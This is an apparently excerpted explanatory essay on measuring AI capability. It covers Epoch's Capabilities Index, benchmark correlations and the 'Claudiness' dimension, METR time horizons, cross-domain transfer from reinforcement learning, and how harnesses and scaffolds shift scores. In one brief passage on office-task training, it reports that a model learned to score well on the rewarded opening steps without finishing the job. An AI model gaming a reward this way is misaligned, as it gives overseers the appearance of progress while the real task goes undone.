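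Marcus has good reason to say that METR's figure doesn't establish a general jump, but his evidence that there wasn't one is weak because it relies on converting another company's numbers. The evidence for a jump in exploiting security weaknesses is much stronger, since AISI and Epoch AI reached that conclusion by different methods.

AISI and XLANG Lab both tested GPT-5.5, which allows a more direct comparison between domains. In security, it exceeded both of AISI's trends and passed five of the six tasks that take people eight hours or more. In computer use, it finished none of the tasks that take people longer than 163 minutes. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, since an agent passes many security tasks by producing one correct piece of text, while an office task may require it to get more than two dozen details right. The agents also had different tools and budgets. But results this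 far apart would be very unlikely if the model were equally capable in every domain.

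## Whether one general ability explains the scores

A single ability could explain GPT-5.5's results in both security and office work despite the gap between them, because long office tasks may be harder for every model. That explanation would be in doubt if the models' ranking changed between domains, with those better at security scoring worse at office work.

Models mostly keep the same order from one published benchmark to another. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen varied benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* says such tables are common and asks why tests that supposedly measure different things agree so well.

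### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this agreement into a score. It exists because single benchmarks soon stop distinguishing between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and a terrible one may both score 0%, so a benchmark can rank only the models that score between its extremes. The paper's method combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of ability, and Epoch AI applies it to 41 benchmarks.

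Each model gets one number, its ability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. A logistic curve links them:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises with ability. For example, two invented benchmarks might both have a difficulty of 140 on Epoch's scale, but slopes of 0.1 and 0.3 per point. A model at 150 would score σ(0.1 × (150 − 140)) = σ(1), or 73%, on the first benchmark and σ(0.3 × (150 − 140)) = σ(3), or 95%, on the second.

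| Model's ability | Score at slope 0.1 | Score at slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 5% |
| 140 | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 73% | 95% |
| 160 | 88% | Over 99% |

The steep benchmark separates models near 140 very well but is useless above 150. The shallow one covers a wider range less sharply.

METR's formula for time horizons has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the time a task takes humans as the difficulty. Epoch has no such external scale and has to infer difficulty from the scores. Nguyen and Fithian write that this lets Epoch combine many kinds of benchmark but makes the result harder to interpret than a number of minutes.

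The inference depends on models that took more than one test. Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 1. Model P took only the old test and scored 50%, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. Model Q scored 88% on the old test, which puts its ability 2 units above P's, because σ(2) is 88%. Q scored 27% on the new test, which puts that test's difficulty 1 unit above Q's ability, because σ(−1) is 27%. Model R took only the new test and scored 50%, so its ability is 3 units above P's, even though they share no test. Real scores never agree this neatly, so a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all of them.

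The formula does not fix the zero point or the size of the unit. For example, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 2.7 under an earlier choice of scale. A score of 150 therefore means nothing by itself, and it does not indicate 15% more ability than a score of 130.

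A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Some of these results come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones, so Epoch AI adds its own test runs and results from independent leaderboards. Epoch AI can't fully correct for developers who train towards particular benchmarks, and it suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the true gap between open and closed models is wider than their scores indicate. Each update refits everything, so scores also change slightly even for models with no new results.

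### From index points to time horizons

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. o3 and GPT-5 allow a rough check. Epoch AI puts o3 at 147.1, about 2.9 points below GPT-5, which corresponds to 0.59 of a doubling, or a horizon 1.5 times as long. METR measured o3's horizon at 121 minutes on TH1.1, so the predicted horizon for GPT-5 is about 182 minutes. METR measured 214 minutes, with a wide interval around it.

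The rule of 5 points per doubling also converts score trends into growth rates. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before they answer. A rise of 14 points is 2.8 doublings, so growth is about sevenfold a year, or one doubling every 130 days. TH1.1 gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, but 89 days for models since 2024.

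The rule gives a fair idea of the pace but can be quite wrong for a given period. Epoch stated it only for the time of the launch, and both the index and METR's suite have changed since.

### How strongly benchmarks agree

Epoch AI measured the agreement between benchmarks with rank correlations. These compare the order in which two benchmarks place the same models: 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Across 17 benchmarks, the median was 0.73. For pairs from the same category, such as two maths tests, it was 0.79, and for pairs from different categories it was 0.68. (The method note on the same page counts 15 benchmarks and gives the last two figures in the opposite order. That must be a slip, since Epoch's conclusion is that agreement is nearly as high across categories as within them.)

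A fall from 0.79 to 0.68 is small. If maths and coding depended on separate abilities, we would expect maths tests to agree with each other much better than with coding tests. The index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the index is calculated from them. Its correlation with one benchmark was only 0.46.

Epoch also ran a principal component analysis, a standard way to find out how many separate dimensions a table of scores contains. It works like this:

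1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Epoch took benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models.
2. Subtract the column's average from each score, so that only the differences between models remain.
3. Give every benchmark a weight, add up each model's weighted scores, and search for the weights that spread the models out as far as possible (with a limit on the total size of the weights). This weighted sum is the first component.
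4. Search for a second weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much as possible of the variation left over. Continue in the same way for the rest.
5. Repeat the analysis on random numbers in a table of the same shape. A component no larger than its random counterpart is probably noise.

If scores on two benchmarks always rise and fall together, the first component is essentially their sum, and the second is their difference, which hardly varies and can be ignored.

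In Epoch's data, the first component captured about half of the variation, far more than any other. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for the GPQA Diamond science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model with a high value on this component therefore tends to do well on all of those benchmarks, and Epoch calls the component "general capability".

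Half of the variation is a large share for one component, but the other half remains unexplained by it. If many benchmarks all correlated with each other at 0.73, the first component would capture about three quarters of the variation. A share of one half fits an average correlation of roughly 0.5. The two analyses used different benchmarks and statistics, so the figures needn't match, but the lower one is a reason not to read too much into 0.73. The estimated scores probably also make the table look more uniform than it is, because the estimates are based on the assumption that models with similar results on some tests have similar results on the rest.

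### The second dimension

The second component was about as large as the analysis of random data would allow by chance, so Epoch treats it as borderline. These benchmarks have the largest weights:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Desktop software | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Desktop software | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | A factory-building game | 0.33 |
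| Video-MME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

A model has a high value on this component if, for its general level, it is good at acting through software and poor at vision and advanced maths. An Epoch employee recognised Anthropic's Claude in the table, and the dimension became known as "Claudiness". The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Noise would be unlikely to sort the models by company, so the dimension is probably real even though it is small.

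The twelve benchmarks that make up 80% of the first component test mostly science questions, maths and coding, and none tests office or desktop work. The agent benchmarks are prominent only in the second component, so the first, "general" component describes them less well than its name suggests. This matters for general autonomy because models that differed little in general capability could differ noticeably in how well they operated a computer.

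The analysis doesn't show why the first component is so large. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers improve all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

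Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. Epoch considers this evidence weak and suggests a better test would be to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and check whether its scores correlate with the general component. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what a model saw in training and so can't tell what is unusual for it. The alternative is to study directly how training in one domain affects performance in another.

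The difference between the worlds matters a great deal for forecasts, because in the contingent world a domain would stop improving if developers stopped investing in it, even as the index rose.

### Models released years apart

Benchmark scores can correlate across models even if the tests have little in common, because a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 on nearly any test. Similarly, height correlates strongly with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age, and the correlation mostly disappears among children born in the same month.

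The following eight models are invented.

| Model | Released | Coding | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| B | 2023 | 14% | 16% |
| C | 2023 | 18% | 5% |
| D | 2023 | 22% | 12% |
| E | 2026 | 70% | 58% |
| F | 2026 | 75% | 66% |
| G | 2026 | 80% | 55% |
| H | 2026 | 85% | 62% |

The rank correlation between coding and office work is zero among the four models from 2023 and also zero among the four from 2026. Across all eight it is 0.76, slightly higher than Epoch's median. Adding a third generation of four models with the same pattern at higher scores would raise the correlation to about 0.90. A principal component analysis of this table would find one dominant dimension with positive weights on both tests, but that dimension would reflect little besides release date.

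Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. Its data for METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Its data for Fiction.liveBench include only models released since December 2024, whose order could more easily differ from one benchmark to another.

The real correlations still mean something, despite the invented table. Coding and office work both improved enormously between the two generations, and that needs an explanation, whether the cause is fundamental or incidental. This shared improvement also supports a forecast that next year's best model will be better at both. But it doesn't help a company choose between models E, F, G and H. A company that picked H for its coding score would get the second-best model for office work.

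### Models of one season

Models released within a few months of each other are a harder test, because the index has much less information to separate them. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 31 March 2025 and o3 on 16 April. Epoch AI puts Gemini at 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3, and o3 at 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The intervals overlap, so even their order on the general scale is uncertain.

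Suppose o3 is correctly ranked above Gemini. On a benchmark whose difficulty equals Gemini's ability, with a slope of 0.1 per ability point, Gemini's expected score would be 50% and o3's about 56%. The one-ability model explains about 86% of the variation in benchmark scores, according to figures Lewis cites from the Rosetta Stone paper. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the remaining 14% amounts to a typical error of about 9 percentage points in each AI model's score, which is larger than the gap between o3 and Gemini. If these errors are independent, o3 would score below Gemini on about one such benchmark in three. It would almost never score below a model 28 ability points lower, a gap equal to two years of progress at the recent rate.

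The one-ability model can fit the whole table very well and still be a poor guide to choosing between models of about the same age, which is the choice people nearly always face. The 86% comes largely from differences between generations. Among models of similar age, a strength such as Claudiness can easily outweigh a difference of two or three index points. XLANG Lab's results fit this, since GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 on one part of a computer-use benchmark and lost to it on another.

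A direct test would compute the correlations separately for each season and then average them, but each season would have few models. Epoch required at least five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. When five models' results on two benchmarks are unrelated, chance still produces a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Averaging over dozens of pairs would only partly reduce the effect of chance, because the same few models would appear in all of them.

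### One factor, three factors or a list of demands

Psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether human test scores reflect one general ability or several, and researchers have applied the methods from that debate to language models. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac analysed a much larger set of models and found a strong general factor. The models in both studies are now outdated, and none could have completed the long agent tasks on which today's models differ most.

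The two results conflict less than they seem to. Three factors can be correlated with each other, and a single higher-level factor will then summarise much of the data. The number of factors analysts report also depends on which tests they include. An analysis of three arithmetic tests and one translation test will rarely find a separate factor for translation, because identifying a factor requires several tests that share it. Differences in model size can inflate the general factor, as differences in release date do.

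ADeLe, a method from 2025, analyzes the questions instead of the correlations, rating how much each question demands of particular abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or attention. A model's profile is the level of demand it can usually meet on each scale. Two benchmarks meant to test reasoning may make quite different demands, and a low score may come from a demand that nobody meant to include. For example, a model might fail a physics test because the questions are long, which its profile could reveal but an overall score could not.

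Such a profile can in principle predict the result on a new task from the task's demands, without any earlier results on that task. This is an advantage over the ECI, which can't estimate a benchmark's difficulty until models have attempted it. But the ratings of a task's demands have to include whatever makes it hard. In OSWorld 2.0, agents failed to close an advertisement that drifted across the screen, a task that someone rating only reasoning and knowledge would have called trivial.

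### Whether the steps are equal

The uses of an index discussed so far require only that it put models in the right order and predict their scores. Claims about the pace of progress, such as "progress has doubled", also require that a point near the top of the scale represent as much improvement as a point near the bottom. Epoch AI says that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis denies that any existing measure of AI capability has this property.

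The step from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 30 to 40, but equal steps in exam marks don't necessarily mean equal steps in ability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths exam has probably done better than someone who gets 4, but it would be wrong to call them 50% better at maths.

On the ECI, the logistic curve determines how much ability a rise in score represents. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. With a straight line, the second rise would be only about 1.65 times the first. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve did, so the data give little reason to prefer either.

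Lewis considers this a minor problem for the overall picture, because almost any reasonable curve gives a similar chart. Replacing each model's index score with its rank changes little, since the two correlate at 0.97. A more serious problem is the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its difficulty and slope. If benchmarks can have curves of any rising shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

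The benchmarks also change over time, because people write new tests to separate the models then available. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without a statistical correction that pulls the estimates together. Many of the new tests involve maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The 2024 acceleration in the ECI could therefore come partly from what Lewis calls giving "reasoning tests to the reasoning models".

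Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers evidence on the other side. It fitted several kinds of trend to four measures and compared how well each trend predicted results not used in the fitting. The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Lewis replies that these three may share a fault. METR's suite combines the one-step SWAA questions with the longer HCAST tasks, and the acceleration begins roughly where models finish SWAA and start on HCAST. If HCAST separates models more sharply, steady progress would look faster from that point on. The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a single benchmark that doesn't combine sets of tasks in this way, and it showed no acceleration.

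Changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed lowers its 50% horizon on METR's suite by about a quarter. The extra passes make the fitted curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. This odd result supports the idea that the two parts of the suite have different slopes.

Lewis admits that this is far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if the models' progress had really accelerated and the newer benchmarks happened to be steeper. The acceleration also coincides with a real change in how developers build models, so the tests alone seem unlikely to explain it, though its size is more doubtful than its existence.

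Time horizons have this problem too, even though a minute is a fixed unit. METR's corrected estimates are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If equal differences in minutes were equal advances in ability, the 426-minute gap between these two versions would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

Lewis's explanation is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A child who is still learning multiplication may need seconds for a sum and would need years for a doctoral exam question, but the difference in mathematical ability between the child and a doctoral student doesn't seem like a factor of millions. If that is right, exponential growth in time horizons and linear growth on the ECI describe the same progress, as the rule of 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon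 already suggests, and neither shows whether "true" capability is growing steadily or explosively.

The dispute matters for current claims about the speed of AI progress. In November 2026 METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its central finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's progress on the ECI has roughly doubled in speed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If the same improvement earned 15 points in the newest part of the scale but 10 in earlier parts, a measured doubling would be a true speed-up of only 1.33 times.

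Nobody has shown that the scale is stretched by that much, or even in that direction, and METR also used other kinds of evidence. But outsiders can't weigh most of that evidence, because Anthropic had METR redact the majority of what METR found most informative. The published index scores alone are weaker evidence for the factor of two than for the claim that progress has sped up.

### Predicting a domain nobody has tested

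An index can predict benchmark scores even if equal steps on its scale don't represent equal differences in ability. Stretching the top half of the scale and redrawing every benchmark's curve to match would leave the predictions unchanged. This makes prediction a more solid use of an index than those that require equal steps, provided that other models have already attempted the benchmark. If twenty models have taken it, its difficulty and slope are fairly well known, and the index gives a reasonable estimate of the twenty-first model's score.

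In a domain with no such results, the index can at most suggest how models rank. How reliable that ranking is depends on which correlation applies. Suppose ability in each of two domains follows a bell curve and a model is one standard deviation above average in the first. At a correlation of 0.68, Epoch's figure between categories, the model has an 82% chance of being above average in the second. If the correlation among contemporaries were only 0.3, the chance would be 62%, not much better than a coin toss. Both percentages describe only how a model compares with others, and even the best model in a domain may fail nearly all of the tasks in it.

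Epoch AI's domain-specific indices for maths, software engineering and security are a partial remedy. Epoch calculates an index for a model when it has at least two benchmark results in that domain. If a model has a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155, its maths results are those expected of a model with a general index of 160, and its other results are weaker. The maths and software engineering indices reuse benchmarks from the general index, whereas the security index adds many others.

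These indices form a limited capability profile. Epoch scales each one to the level of the general index, so they show how a model compares with other models but not whether a domain is hard for all of them. Such a profile would not show the large gap between software tasks and office tasks, because that gap affects nearly every model. The general index, in turn, may give a highly specialised model a low score even if the model is excellent in its own domain.

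Converting index points into hours is also risky. Naam argues that time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores dramatically overestimate the length of research tasks that AI can complete in practice. The rule of 5 points per doubling came from METR's tasks and may not hold for other kinds of work.

An inexpensive way to check whether a general index predicts performance on a particular kind of task is to test a few older models first. Suppose an accounting firm writes 100 invoice tasks and tries them on three models with index scores of 130, 140 and 150, which complete 10%, 20% and 35%. A logistic curve fitted to these results has a slope of about 0.08 per index point and predicts that a model at 160 would complete about 54%. If the three models had instead completed 35%, 10% and 20%, the index would not help predict performance on invoices, and the firm would have to test the new model directly.

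## How training and test set-up make a model look specialised

A model that passes most programming tasks may fail most of an accounting firm's invoice tasks because it learned less about invoices than about code, or because the firm tested it under worse conditions, for instance with a tool that garbles scanned pages. The capability profile looks the same either way. A better tool can fix a bad test quickly, but closing a gap in learning usually takes more training.

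### Training that needs a checker

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Developers then improve it by reinforcement learning, often on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check automatically and quickly. One round works roughly like this:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, often 8 or 16.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
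3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts, and less likely to repeat what it did in the worse ones.

A common formula for step 3 is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that this happens 43% of the time when each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, and 66% of the time when the chance is 5%. The procedure therefore works best on tasks the model can already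 do sometimes, so it tends to build on the model's existing strengths.

Maths and code suit this training better than most kinds of work because a program can compare a final number with the right answer, or run software against tests, in seconds and at almost no cost. Rein told AXRP that it is really hard to write code that verifies whether a piece of fiction is good.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) describe a training set called Guru in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built it to reach beyond maths and code, but 79% of its 92,000 examples still came from those two domains. The other four domains are science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. They started with about 685,000 examples and removed duplicates, faulty questions and ones that were too easy or apparently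 impossible. Only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions survived, partly because a fixed rule often can't mark scientific answers. A small language model marked them instead, and because its marking was less reliable, they filtered the questions more strictly.

Developers can write checkers for office work too, but it takes more effort. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 tasks with spreadsheets, calendars, web browsers and other office tools, and a program compared the final files with a list of criteria. In a trial with four attempts per task, only 16.8% of the tasks had at least one complete success. All-or-nothing rewards would therefore have taught the model little, so they gave partial credit. An earlier scheme, which rewarded the opening parts of an attempt separately, had failed because the model learned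 to do well on the openings without finishing the job.

### How far skills transfer

Training a model in maths and code does not always improve its other skills. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in maths, the gains had not carried over to other domains. These models differed in size, data and training method, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same maths problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right final answer. Another was trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate correct worked solutions from a larger model.

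| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest maths) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

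Imitation and reinforcement learning both taught the model maths, but imitation made it worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. A model can therefore become a specialist by losing skills as well as by gaining them. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much less than imitation did, which may be why it harmed the model's other skills less.

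The case for broad transfer from maths is weaker than it looks from the summary figure, which is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in maths. For reinforcement learning, the figure is about 80% on other reasoning tests, mostly because the score on the planning test rose sixfold from a very low start. Without that test, it would be about 15%. Models at this early stage can also score badly because they don't answer in the form a test expects, so some of the gain may have little to do with reasoning.

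Cheng and colleagues trained models on 3,000 examples from one domain of the Guru dataset at a time and tested each model on all six domains. Scores in maths, code and science improved even when the training examples came from other domains, while scores in logic, simulation and tables hardly improved without examples from the same domain. Training on a mixture of all six domains worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, or better.

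The researchers' explanation is that the original models had already been trained on so much maths, code and science that almost any further training brought out this knowledge, whereas the less familiar domains required new learning. Results from repeated attempts fit this explanation, at least for the smaller model. On AIME problems, the original version caught up with the further-trained one when each had 64 attempts and needed only one right answer. On a type of logic puzzle, the further-trained version stayed ahead. But further training helped the larger model on AIME at any number of attempts, so it seems to have done more than bring out existing knowledge.

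Their results also suggest that specialising can make a model worse at some other tasks. A model trained mostly on difficult maths scored 21.7% on AIME, compared with 15.8% for one trained on a mix of easy and hard problems. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, it scored 73.1%, compared with 82.3% for the model trained on the mix.

Training with automatic checks seems to help less with open-ended work. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the training questions and the source of the reward separately. Training on maths with an automatic checker raised a small model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 58.5% to 82.9%. Training on chat requests, with whole answers scored by a reward model trained on human preferences, raised it about as much. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to open-ended requests, maths training raised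 the score from 4.3% to 29.9%, but chat training raised it to 61.2%. An existing model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers scored only 30.3%, so more of the same data probably wouldn't close the gap. The language model used as the judge may share some of the reward model's preferences, so human readers might see a smaller difference.

These tests mostly involve a single answer. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found much less transfer for agents that act over many steps. They trained small models in one of five text environments, such as an online shop or a simulated household, and tested them in all five. The 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 41 percentage points in the environment it was trained in and 3 points in the others. Training in a simple grid world cut its score in the shop from 28.6% to 10.3%,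 but training on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. The models apparently learned a lot about how each environment works and much less about how to act as an agent in general.

The office-task experiment was more encouraging. None of its 363 tasks involved software engineering, but the trained model improved from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Mehta and colleagues think the model picked up better working habits. The share of its SWE-Bench Pro runs that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and it added far fewer lines of code. Still, these gains of 5.8 and 2.8 points were much smaller than the 17.5 points it gained on new office tasks. The results also come from a single training run by Surge AI, a company that sells training data. The model had first imitated a stronger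 one, and some of its habits may have come from that.

Variety probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments. A model can do well in a single environment by learning its commands, while training on 27 categories of office task does more to reward habits that work in all of them. Xi and colleagues also got better overall results when they mixed environments. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training on about 2,000 tool-use tasks from many synthetic environments, which added 7.8 and 9.8 points on two agent benchmarks and left scores in maths, science and coding the same or slightly higher. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) claims that training in about 120,000 coding environments also improved performance on other agent tasks and maths, though this is the developer's own account.

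Training a model on one coding task doesn't necessarily improve its performance on another that looks similar. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), training a model to write documentation for large projects improved its ability to repair such projects more than training it on short stand-alone programs did.

If skills transfer only partly between domains, developers can still make a model's capabilities more even by training it in every domain. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in practice environments for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if training on code were enough. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the specialised data might also transfer well to other domains.

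### One model, two harnesses

The test itself can also create a gap, as in GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the agent gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The agent scores higher if it completes levels in few actions compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores published on the same day, 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another.

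The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when a game gets long, which is called compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
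|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The reasoning setting makes a large difference on the Standard harness but almost none on the Provider Adapter, where Astra with no reasoning effort beats its own best Standard score by 34 points. The best run on the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 on the Standard harness.

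OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

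Much of Sol's apparent weakness on the non-public games came from the test. Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness. Compared with its maths results, that score would have made it look like a specialist that couldn't cope with unfamiliar games, but it had already beaten Pokémon FireRed with a different scaffold.

But the set-up explains only part of Astra's lead over Sol. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times Sol's 7.8%, so it is clearly the better player. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch was 99.9% against 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this mixes the two harnesses, which makes the advance look even larger.

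Astra's two scores measure different things, and neither is the true one. The Provider Adapter score better reflects what customers can get from the model with the developer's own features. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, and it also tests a real skill, deciding what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage under those conditions. In a capability profile, it is most important that all the rows are tested with similar scaffolds. If the coding score came from a developer's polished scaffold and the games score from a minimal one, the profile would partly reflect the scaffolds.

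### Tools, tokens and attempts

Tools can matter as much as memory. An agent that can open a spreadsheet file directly doesn't have to find the right cell in a screenshot. A tight token budget mostly hurts performance on long tasks, as AISI found when GPT-5.5 solved its last long security task only after the token limit was removed.

Extra attempts help in some domains much more than in others. If an agent has a 20% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. But the success is only useful if someone can recognise it. In security this is often easy, because a working attack gives the agent access it didn't have before. It is harder with five drafts of a business plan, where a poor judge may well pick a bad one.

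Some scaffolds include this checking. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves a program for one task using feedback on each version. These loops need a reliable feedback signal, just as reinforcement learning does. Generous test conditions therefore tend to help most in the domains where training has already helped most, and can make a profile look more uneven than it would with a single attempt.

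### How METR avoids tuning to the test

An evaluator who wants a model's best performance has to try several scaffolds, but reporting the highest score can overstate the model's ability. Suppose eight scaffolds are equally good and the agent passes half of all tasks with any of them. If each scaffold is tried on 20 tasks, chance alone will give the scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The best of the eight will score about 66% on average, which overstates the agent's ability by 16 points.

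METR avoids this by choosing its scaffold on separate development tasks and holding out the main suite. In the example, the winning scaffold would drop back to about 50% on the held-out tasks, and METR would report that score. Holding out the suite also guards against subtler mistakes, such as adding a hint to the prompt because it solves one of the test tasks.

Held-out tasks can't show whether another scaffold would have done better, and they don't make a scaffold suitable for other kinds of work. If the development tasks are mostly software tasks, the evaluator will find and fix failures that occur in software, but the agent may still struggle with office work because of problems nobody looked for.

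A fair capability profile needs development tasks in every domain and a similar amount of tuning for each. If a few days' work on the scaffold raises a weak score sharply, the earlier score was too low. If the score stays about the same, the model probably lacks the skill.

### What a specialised variant reveals

Some developers sell models tuned for a particular job. Epoch AI's examples are OpenAI's Codex series and Tab, a model from the code-editor company Cursor. A high coding score for such a variant shows how well its base model can code after further training, but overstates how well the base model codes without it. The score also gives little information about other domains, where the variant may have improved or got worse.

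Even a model already specialised in programming can have a lot of room to improve. In their coding experiment, Mehta and colleagues started with one such model, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 Code, and trained a small add-on to its weights using 1,700 tasks. The reward for a change to existing software was the share of new requirements the change met, or zero if the change broke anything that used to work.

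| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairs in existing projects) | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (new features in existing projects) | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Marathon (complete systems, built over hours) | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The gain on SWE-Marathon is only four tasks, from one to five out of 20, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that its tasks work. But two of these benchmarks used scaffolds that were not part of the model's training, and the model improved on both, so it hadn't just learned the quirks of one scaffold.

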